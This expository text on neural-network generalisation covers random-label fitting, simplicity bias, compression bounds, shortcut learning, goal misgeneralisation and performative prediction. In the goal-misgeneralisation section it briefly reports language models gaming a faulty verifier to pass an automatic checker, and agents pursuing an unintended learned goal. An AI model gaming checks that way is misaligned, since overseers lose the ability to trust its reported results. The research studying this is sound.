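On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted CIFAR10 perfectly after Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise.

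The VC bound gives no guarantee from m training examples if the class of rules can label those examples in every possible way. Zhang and colleagues prove that even a very small network, with two layers and 2m + d weights, can do this for m examples with d features each. For CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 colour values, that is 103,072 weights.

The random labels count against the idea that training reaches only a small part of what a network could compute. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if the reachable rules formed a small class, almost certainly none would fit random labels, and the network would have made many training errors.

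The aids don't explain the results either. Without them, the network in the table still classified 85.75% of new images correctly. Some networks fitted random labels even with such aids. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these aids are neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes from the experiment that bounds based only on a network's design are usually too weak. A useful bound must also account for factors such as the size of the trained weights, how far the network can be compressed, or the structure of the data.

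### A preference among rules that fit

A learner can have an enormous class of rules and still strongly prefer some of them. If it prefers simple rules, it will choose a complicated one only when no simple rule fits the labels. Such a learner could memorise random labels and still predict well after training on real ones.

In neural networks, a preference for simple hypotheses would be a side effect of their design and training. Zhang and colleagues describe one possible source in linear models, where many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. If stochastic gradient descent starts from zero, it ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

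A preference of this kind could also explain double descent, which Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. Belkin's explanation, as Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, is that a larger class of rules contains every rule in the smaller one, so its simplest perfect fit is at least as simple and may be simpler.

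Fitting wrong labels perfectly may do little harm. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted every label and still predicted better than chance, though their errors rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. In a 2021 analysis of simpler models, Bartlett and colleagues split the fitted function into a smooth part, which makes useful predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noise and has little effect elsewhere.

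### Sampling random networks

One can measure a network's bias towards particular functions before training by setting its weights at random many times and counting how often each function appears. These frequencies act as a prior over functions. Valle-Pérez and colleagues took this approach in 2018, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues extended it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

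Mingard and colleagues used functions that take seven binary digits and return a 0 or a 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 such functions. They estimated each function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts roughly how many new patterns appear as one reads the string from left to right. This measure stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string, because no program can compute that length. Other measures gave similar results.

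For a common type of network, the probability P(f) of drawing a function f with complexity K(f) is at most about

2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. This has the form of a simplicity prior, although nobody put one there.

Earlier work could not vary networks' preference for simple functions much, so some other property of networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by using a type of network in which it declines as the spread of the random weights increases. They trained networks with spreads of 1 and 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

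The network with the weaker preference for simplicity made many more errors on simple target functions. It typically learned a function more complex than the target, while the other network typically learned a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

Even under the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so complex functions far outnumber simple ones. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K/2), a single 20-bit function is about a trillion times as likely as a single 100-bit function, but the 100-bit functions as a group are about a trillion times as likely as the 20-bit group. If the probability falls as 2^(−K), the two groups are equally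 likely. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this balance in the network with a spread of 1.

They also tried discarding all functions above a maximum complexity. When the maximum was below the target's complexity, the networks usually couldn't fit the training data. When it was above, raising it further made the random learner steadily worse, consistent with the Occam bound, but hardly affected the network with the stronger preference. Networks with a spread far below 1 behaved broadly like this one.

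In practice, people train networks with stochastic gradient descent rather than random sampling, so the argument also needs a link between the two. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, cites a comparison across many data sets and network designs. To a first approximation, training finds each function as often as sampling random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the data. This is good evidence that design matters more than the details of training, though the sharpest tests of the simplicity preference used functions with only seven binary inputs.

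### The case for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks do well across many fields because they share a low-complexity structure with real data sets. In a 2025 position paper, Wilson wrote that reproducing Zhang and colleagues' results takes only a flexible class of hypotheses, a requirement to fit the data and a preference for simple solutions. The results don't depend on anything peculiar to neural networks, since Wilson and Izmailov had already reproduced them with Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method that can fit almost anything but prefers very simple functions.

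Compression bounds can turn such a preference into a guarantee. If someone chooses a code for networks in advance, trains a network and then compresses it to L bits, the Occam bound applies to the compressed network, however many weights the original had. If a network fits CIFAR10's 50,000 real labels and compresses to 10,000 bits, then with 99% confidence its error on new images is at most about 14%. A typical random labelling takes about 166,000 bits to write down, so a compressed network that fits it cannot be much shorter. At that length the formula gives 230%, which guarantees nothing, so the bound distinguishes real labels from random ones, which VC dimension could not do.

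Zhou and colleagues applied this approach to ImageNet in 2019, and Lotfi and colleagues applied it to language models in two 2024 papers. The second of these papers treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as a data point, so the bound is based on many more data points. These papers describe their bounds as non-vacuous, which roughly means that they guarantee better performance than guessing. Such a bound may still be far above the network's actual error. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count these bounds as positive evidence but consider it unclear whether such explanations cover networks used in practice.

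### Small weights and short programs

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a direct link between small weights and short programs. The theorem concerns networks that apply the same block of computation repeatedly and can use as much memory as they need, so they can run any computer program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and has a limited size. For a function f, let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights of any such network that computes f. Then

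N(f) / δ² ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and the ratio of the two sides tends to one as K(f) grows.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A network can be written as a program that lists its nonzero weights. Each nonzero weight adds at least δ² to the sum, so a small sum means a short list, and most of the list's bits record the weights' positions. A program can be turned into a network by storing its bits in the positions of a few nonzero weights in a large table of zeros, then adding a small circuit that reads the table and runs the program. For a program of about a million bits, the formula gives roughly 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size.

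Musat also derives an Occam bound in which the sum of squared weights replaces description length. This could help explain why weight decay improves predictions, sometimes long after a network has memorised its training data.

The theorem describes only the best possible network and does not show whether training finds it. The link to the best compression also requires a suitable weight penalty, whose strength depends on the task. Most networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had no loop, and they predicted well even without weight decay. Musat replies that other features of training, such as early stopping, also favour small weights.

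The link does not extend easily to random sampling. Musat considers looped networks whose weights are drawn independently. As the networks grow, either the chance that their squared weights have a small sum tends to zero, or almost all of the networks never produce output. Mingard and colleagues' evidence for a simplicity prior therefore does not carry over automatically to networks that can run any program.

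### The missing step

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these accounts rely on a different kind of simplicity from the classical theorems, which concern the size of a whole class of rules. The newer accounts instead describe a preference for individual functions that are smooth, have small weights or have short descriptions. They know of no comparable theorem that links these properties to good predictions, and whether a function has a short description depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, calling the preference Occam's razor makes a substantial assumption about the task look like a familiar principle of method.

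Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that compression bounds, which seem to supply the missing theorem, are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code. Whether they are depends on the learning problem. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues attributed this compressibility to the large amount of structure in real data, but Sterkenburg and colleagues regard that as another assumption about the learning problem.

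A compression bound is still a valid guarantee for a particular network once someone has compressed it, but it does not explain why a compressible network could fit photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that this leaves the explanation incomplete.

The classical theory also needs a hypothesis class that suits the task. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 18. The observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. One class contains all functions of the form ax + b, and another all those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each class has 361 members, one of which fits the data. The linear function that fits predicts f(0) = 0, while the cubic predicts f(0) = 9. The theory treats the two classes equally because they are the same size, although most people would find the cubic class contrived.

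Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this, but with a small hypothesis class, a poor match will probably lead to high training error. A network that can fit any labels can have low training error even when the match is poor, as its perfect training score on random labels shows.

### Which tasks suit the preference?

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple rules alone does not justify preferring them, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem, and the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it too. They accept much of Goldblum and colleagues' argument but ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why".

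They propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has, such as existing software and data. A predictor is then simple if a short program can build it from those materials. They prove that a version of Solomonoff's mixture with access to this information satisfies

mixture's loss − rival's loss ≤ information in the rival's program about the data + a constant.

The information on the right counts only what the learner did not already have. A rival can therefore predict much better than the mixture only if its program already contains information about the data that the learner lacked. This is a strong reason to prefer predictors that are easy to reach from what the learner knows, but it does not ensure that the mixture predicts well. There is also some evidence that modern networks resemble this mixture, but Ebtekar and colleagues describe it as preliminary.

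Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several other ways to justify the preference. One is to assume that the world is simple, but they find this assumption too strong and too general. Another is to argue that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A third is to study one kind of data at a time. Batterman and Woodward (2025), for example, trace networks' success on images to specific statistical regularities in photographs.

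Teney and colleagues' work supports this narrower approach. They attribute the usual simplicity preference to ReLU, a common network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In 2025 they reported that networks with ReLU are close to the best choice for classifying images but less suitable for other tasks, including learning from tables. A lender's records of income and credit history are a table, so success with photographs is weak evidence that the same preference suits lending.

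### Test data from the training source

Both sides in this dispute assume that test cases come from the same source as training cases. Mingard and colleagues draw both sets from one distribution, and the compression bounds also depend on this assumption. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but one that is not in question in the puzzle.

The seven-digit functions show how much generalisation depends on how the training inputs are chosen. Suppose the correct output copies the second digit when the first is 0 and reverses it when the first is 1. If the 64 training inputs were a random sample, about half would begin with 1, and a network would have evidence of the reversal. If they were instead the 64 inputs that begin with 0, the simpler rule "copy the second digit" would fit them all but be wrong on all the other 64. A stronger preference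 for simplicity would make a network more likely to choose that rule.

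## Shortcut learning in neural networks, from 2018

The rule "copy the second digit" is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

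At least three rules fit the training pictures. One uses shape, one uses position, and one counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. A test on pictures from the same source can't distinguish these rules, because all three give the right answers there. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about models that detect fake news and sarcasm partly from the length of a text. If researchers split one data set at random into training and test cases, the shortcut works equally well in both parts.

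Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate. This would have kept working on more scans from the same hospitals. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a misleading feature can reduce error on data from the training source. The i.i.d. guarantees therefore don't rule out shortcuts.

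### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which features image networks use. They made 1,280 images in 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then labeled the object in each image. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet photographs, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for three other networks.

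Texture is often enough to identify the object in a photograph. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70% of the time. To remove this shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Its top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs was 82.6%, while the network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted ones.

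Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the diagnosis. They point out that the elephant's skin also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the cat. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose shape. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. After the same shuffling, people kept 76%, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern method kept 62%.

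This comparison is not quite even, because in Burgert and colleagues' checks a nearly identical filter left about half of the measured texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the measured shape. But both experiments suggest that the older networks depended on local detail much more than people do, and that different training can reduce this dependence.

### Ignoring a feature that predicts just as well

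Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets that controlled how simple and how useful each feature was, neither of which was controlled in the texture experiments. In one data set, each of the 50,000 training images had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

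To find out which half of each image a network used, they shuffled one half among the images and left the other in place. Shuffling the digits made the predictions of all four network designs useless, but shuffling the photographs had no effect, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the photographs.

They also used artificial features, measuring simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. A simple feature separates the classes with one cut, while in a complex one the classes alternate in several bands. When a network was given one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each perfectly predictive, it used only the simple one.

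In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right. The networks still used the simple feature and got about 5% of test cases wrong, although they could reach 100% accuracy when that feature was absent. The preference for simplicity therefore increased error even on new cases from the same source as the training data. Neither averaging the predictions of several networks nor training on examples altered to cause mistakes fixed the problem. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens widely outside data sets like theirs, which separate features far more cleanly than real data do.

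### Birds and backgrounds

Realistic data usually contain some exceptions to a shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst combination of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it fitted these exceptions without learning a rule that worked reliably on similar images. One possible reason is that the exceptions have a shorter description than the rule. Picking out 56 images from 4,795 takes about 436 bits, and describing how waterbirds differ from landbirds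 may take more.

Sagawa and colleagues proposed group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. This achieves little if the network can memorise every image, because the training loss then approaches zero in all groups. They therefore prevented a perfect fit by penalising large weights heavily or by stopping training early. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 84.6% with the penalty and 86.0% with early stopping. With ordinary training, the same restrictions lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3% and 6.7%, because the network could then do well on the common cases only by getting more of the rare ones wrong.

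In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that larger networks could make the problem worse, with lower average error but higher error on minority groups. They propose that such networks favour solutions that require memorising fewer examples, and a network that relies on the background has to memorise only the minority images. Discarding some majority images reduced the error on minority images, but giving minority images more weight did not.

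### What a better rule costs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the minimum description length principle to predict when a learner will abandon a shortcut. For a rule p and N training examples, they compare

total cost = L(p) + N · d(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The term d(p) is the average number of excess bits per example, compared with predictions from the true probabilities. A shortcut has a small L but a larger d. A learner that minimises the total cost switches to the better rule at

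N = (extra model bits) / (bits saved per example).

Suppose the better rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per example. The learner then switches to it at 5,000 / 0.05 = 100,000 examples. With 20,000 examples, the better rule saves only 1,000 bits on the data, less than the 5,000 bits it adds. With 200,000, it saves 10,000 bits.

If the better rule never fails, a saving of 0.05 bits means that the shortcut fails on about 0.56% of examples. The learner therefore switches after it has seen about 560 counterexamples. With fewer, the shortest description is still the shortcut plus a list of its exceptions.

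Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to decide whether the handwritten digit in an image was below 5. In three quarters of the images, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the rest the colours were reversed. Colour therefore gave the right answer for 75% of the images, and shape for all of them. The formula for log loss gives about 0.81 bits per example for a network that used only colour. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

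Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's description length by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and adding up the excess log loss before the predictions stopped improving. By this measure, a simple rule is one that a network learns quickly. They located the observed switch by shuffling one feature at a time across the test images and finding the number of training examples at which the network began to rely more on the other feature. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. When they made colour less reliable, the switch came earlier, as predicted.

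The test used a small network with two hidden layers and images of 32 × 32 pixels. The theory assumes that each rule uses separate features, so it predicts sudden switches, but the networks changed over gradually and used both features for a time. The high correlation is less surprising given that the description lengths came from training the same kind of network. The experiment does establish that the speed at which a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it uses when both are present.

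Shah and colleagues' networks, which kept using the 95% feature, are a possible exception. They had enough data to learn the complex features when the simple one was absent. On Marty and colleagues' account, they may still have had too little data to make switching to the complex features worthwhile. But training may also get stuck on a simple feature that an ideal compressor would drop. Repeating the experiment with much more data could help decide between these explanations.

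### When more data hurts

With still more data, a learner may drop the better rule too. In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues made the digit's shape indicate the right answer only 85% of the time and made the two colour schemes equally common, so that colour alone was useless. They also added a small watermark to each image, using 50 patterns that appeared only with one colour scheme and 50 that appeared only with the other. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the colour scheme and then use the colour to get every answer right.

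Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks at larger amounts. Marty and colleagues predicted this second switch with the same formula. The switch took more data when there were more patterns to memorise. The watermark rule is the best possible one for images from the training source, but it would fail in a new setting with unfamiliar patterns.

In the earlier example, suppose that an environment-specific rule takes 20,000 more bits to describe than the robust rule and saves another 0.02 bits per example. The second threshold is then 20,000 / 0.02 = 1,000,000 examples, so the robust rule gives the shortest total description between 100,000 and 1,000,000 examples. If the environment-specific rule took only 1,000 more bits than the robust rule, the robust rule would never give the shortest total description, and the learner would switch directly from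 the shortcut to the environment-specific rule at about 86,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes protect a robust rule. This is hard to do because it requires knowing both thresholds and which rule is robust. Data from more varied settings seem more useful. They make the shortcut less reliable, which lowers the first threshold, and they should give the learner more patterns to memorise, which raises the second.

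### Choosing cases where the features disagree

If the shortcut and the better rule agree on every example, the better rule saves nothing, and the formula gives no finite switching point. More passive data from the same source cannot help. A feedback loop can create this situation by removing the exceptions. When the lender refuses punctual tenants without a credit history, it removes the only applicants its two rules disagree about.

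Someone who can choose the examples can change the saving per example. If the shortcut gives the wrong answer in half of them, it is no better than a coin toss and requires 1 bit per example, so the network switches to the better feature after 5,000 examples instead of 100,000. A learner that already had both rules would need only one example where the shortcut fails, just as asking for the sixth number is enough to separate the two rules for 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. A network needs more because it also has to learn the better feature.

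However, choosing such cases requires someone to suspect which feature is the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues could make an image of a cat with elephant skin because they already suspected texture. Hospital staff would have to think of the metal token, or at least of differences between hospitals.

Disagreement-based active learning may not avoid this requirement. In this method, a learner trains several networks and requests labels for the cases where their predictions differ. Shah and colleagues found that independently trained networks all relied on the same simple feature. Such networks would all classify an image of a zero above a truck as "car", so the learner would never request its label.

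Remedies that use existing data have a similar limit. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) compares several of these remedies on the bird images. Validation images are images set aside for choosing a method's settings.

| Method | Images that need background labels | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | validation only | 70.7% |
| Train twice, with more weight on the first network's errors | validation only | 86.2% |
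| Discard images from the larger groups | training | 88.1% |
| Group DRO | training | 89.9% |
| Retrain only the last layer on balanced groups | training | 90.7% |

Training twice performs almost as well as the other methods without needing background labels on the training images. It can work because the first network's errors point to the exceptions to the shortcut, so the training data must contain some exceptions. Even knowing the shortcut may not be enough. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group of birds, most existing methods became noticeably less accurate on the worst group. The paper's own method, which allows for changes within groups, held up better.

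### Learned goals

A network that learns to act can pick up the wrong goal in the same way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

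They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them for a different goal from the one it was trained on. An agent that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck. The reward in this experiment was correct. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), by contrast, language models exploited a faulty reward signal by finding shortcuts past an automatic checker.

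The agent collected its own data by playing, but nothing it did in a training level could separate the two goals, because the coin was always at the end. The designers could separate them by changing the levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the agent then learned to find coins anywhere.

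Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show how varied learned goals can be. In one, an agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. In the other, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted.

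In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) look for the informative levels automatically. Their example is a mouse that should find cheese, which is usually in the corner of a maze. If reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 0.5% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average. Training that accepts any result within 0.01 of the best would therefore accept this mouse.

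Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible reward. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible result against this adversary is also within ε of the best reward for any mix of the available mazes. Current training methods only approximate this ideal. In the experiments, these methods were more robust than training on random mazes but still sometimes produced a mouse with the wrong goal.

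The adversary does not need to be told that the corner is a shortcut, but the designer must supply mazes in which the cheese can move and a reward that is still correct there. Otherwise, the adversary has no such mazes to choose. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different approach, in which an agent called ACE keeps learning in the changed levels without receiving any reward there. ACE therefore needs experience of unfamiliar levels instead of rewards in them.

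### Shortcuts in language models

Much of the evidence on language comes from a task in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a standard data set for this task, contradictions often contain words such as "never" and "nothing", so a model can often guess the answer without the first sentence. For a later data set, ANLI, people wrote examples intended to fool strong models, which left fewer such cues.

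Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation*, removed all the nouns from MNLI and ANLI and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. Models that answered directly kept 36–72% of it on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference; the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

The models might have done better on MNLI because they had seen it in training. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the test wrote the second sentences for most of the items, and the rest paired sentences from different versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled the items, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept the 368 on which every label matched the intended answer. When nouns were removed, all eight language models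 kept more of their performance on new items in MNLI's style than on new items written to avoid its cues. Removing function words, such as "not", reversed the advantage. These results favour shortcuts over memory as the explanation, but they don't show how much the models use the cues when the sentences are complete.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning may reduce dependence on the cues, but the evidence comes from one model tested on 400 items per task.

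Sentence structure can also be a shortcut. If most questions about geography in the training data share a grammatical pattern, a model may treat any sentence with that pattern as a question about geography. Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, reports associations of this kind in OLMo-2, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o, and finds that they sometimes override the meaning of the prompt. The paper proposes varying the sentence structures within each topic, so that a model can't infer the topic from the structure.

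## Retraining when predictions change the data, from 2020

A shortcut fails when conditions change, and using a model can change them. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives the example of a bank that uses the number of open credit lines to predict default. Customers may then open more credit lines to improve their chances of approval, so the number no longer predicts default as it did in the old records. The bank can retrain on new records, but customers may respond to the new model too. Whether the cycle ends depends on how strongly they respond.

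### The distribution map

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues stated this problem mathematically and called it performative prediction. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues trace the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that performs an action, such as "I apologize."

Let θ be a model's adjustable numbers. The distribution map D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data that arise once that model is in use. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this map a key device of the framework. In ordinary supervised learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ, but here the model may change both people's features, such as their credit lines, and their outcomes, such as whether they default. In the basic version, the map has no memory, so people respond to each model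 as if it were the first.

R(θ, φ) is the average loss of model θ on the data that arise when model φ is in use. The framework has two goals.

- A model θ\* is performatively stable if R(θ\*, θ\*) ≤ R(θ, θ\*) for every θ. No other model fits the data from θ\*'s own deployment better, so retraining on those data gives θ\* again.
- A model θ\* is performatively optimal if R(θ\*, θ\*) ≤ R(θ, θ) for every θ. Here each rival's loss is measured on the data that the rival's own deployment would produce.

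Stability therefore concerns only on-path data, while optimality also depends on what would have happened off-path.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature x, which is 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx. The prediction affects the coin. With one choice of numbers, the true probability of heads is

½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx.

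The stable model satisfies θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 0.25. When x = 1, it predicts heads with probability 75%, which matches the true probability. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. The lowest possible error is 0.1833, at θ = 1/3. When x = 1, that model predicts 83% while the true probability is 77%, but its more extreme prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

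### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026) state the theorem with three constants in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*.

- The sensitivity, s, limits how far the data move. If two models differ by a distance Δ, the distributions they produce differ by at most sΔ. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
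- The smoothness, β, limits the effect of the data on the loss. Moving a data point by a distance of 1 changes the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, by at most β.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as a function of θ. The larger it is, the less the best-fitting model moves when the slope changes.

Suppose two deployed models differ by Δ. Their data differ by at most sΔ, so the slopes differ by at most βsΔ, and the models that retraining produces differ by at most

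(sβ/γ) · Δ.

If sβ/γ is less than one, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this ratio. If the ratio is one or more, the theorem gives no guarantee.

For example, a shop predicts each product's average daily sales and gives more shelf space to products with high predictions. A product's average sales equal 10 plus s times its prediction. The shop's loss is half the squared error, for which β and γ both equal 1, and it retrains on enough data to ignore chance variation. Each new prediction then equals the average sales that resulted from the previous prediction.

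With s = 0.5, the predictions settle at 20, which is correct because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With s = 1.2, they grow without limit. The only correct prediction would then be −50, which makes no sense for sales, and retraining moves away from it anyway.

Suppose the loss also includes a penalty of 0.25 times the squared prediction, which favours small parameters much as a simplicity prior favours short rules. The penalty raises γ to 1.5, so with s = 1.2 the ratio sβ/γ falls to 0.8. Each new prediction is now the average sales divided by 1.5.

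| Round of retraining | s = 0.5 | s = 1.2 | s = 1.2 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 259.6 | 29.8 |
| In the long run | 20 | no limit | 33.3 |

The penalty on large parameters makes the predictions settle at 33.3, but average sales are then 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50, so the shop's prediction is 16.7 too low. If it had always predicted zero, it would have been only 10 too low, so retraining has made it less accurate. With s = 0.5, the same penalty would lower the prediction from the correct 20 to 10, while average sales would be 15.

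### When no single model is stable

The theorem excludes cases where a small change in a prediction has a large effect. Such cases are common because institutions often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention public schools in Wisconsin, where students below a cutoff receive extra help and the chance of graduation jumps at that cutoff.

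In an extreme version of their example, a school helps a whole year group if the group's predicted chance of graduating is at most one half. Everyone graduates with help and nobody does without it. If the prediction is 0, the school helps, everyone graduates, and retraining changes the prediction to 1. The school then doesn't help the next year group, nobody graduates, and retraining returns the prediction to 0. No prediction is stable, because any prediction up to one half leads to data that favour 1, and any higher prediction leads to data that favour 0.

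Even when a stable model exists, finding it may be impractical. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is PPAD-complete when sβ/γ is well above one. No efficient algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by allowing a mixture of models, from which the institution draws one at random each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. A learner's regret is the total loss of its models minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. Farina and Perdomo prove that any learner with low regret finds a nearly stable mixture, for any distribution map.

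The proof uses the fact that low-regret algorithms keep their guarantee even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the learner's model. The guarantee therefore also holds when people respond to that model. Given the past, each new data point is a fair draw from D(θ) for the current θ, so chance differences between actual and expected losses average out. After T rounds, a mixture that gives equal weight to all T models is stable to within

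regret / T.

If the school starts with a prediction of 0 and retrains on all past year groups instead of only the latest, its predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, approaching one half. For this loss, which lies between 0 and 1, Farina and Perdomo's bound on the expected gap is (ln T + 1)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. The pooled records contain equal numbers of graduates and dropouts, so no single prediction fits them better than one half. But half the year groups still go without help, although everyone would have graduated if the school had never predicted more than one half.

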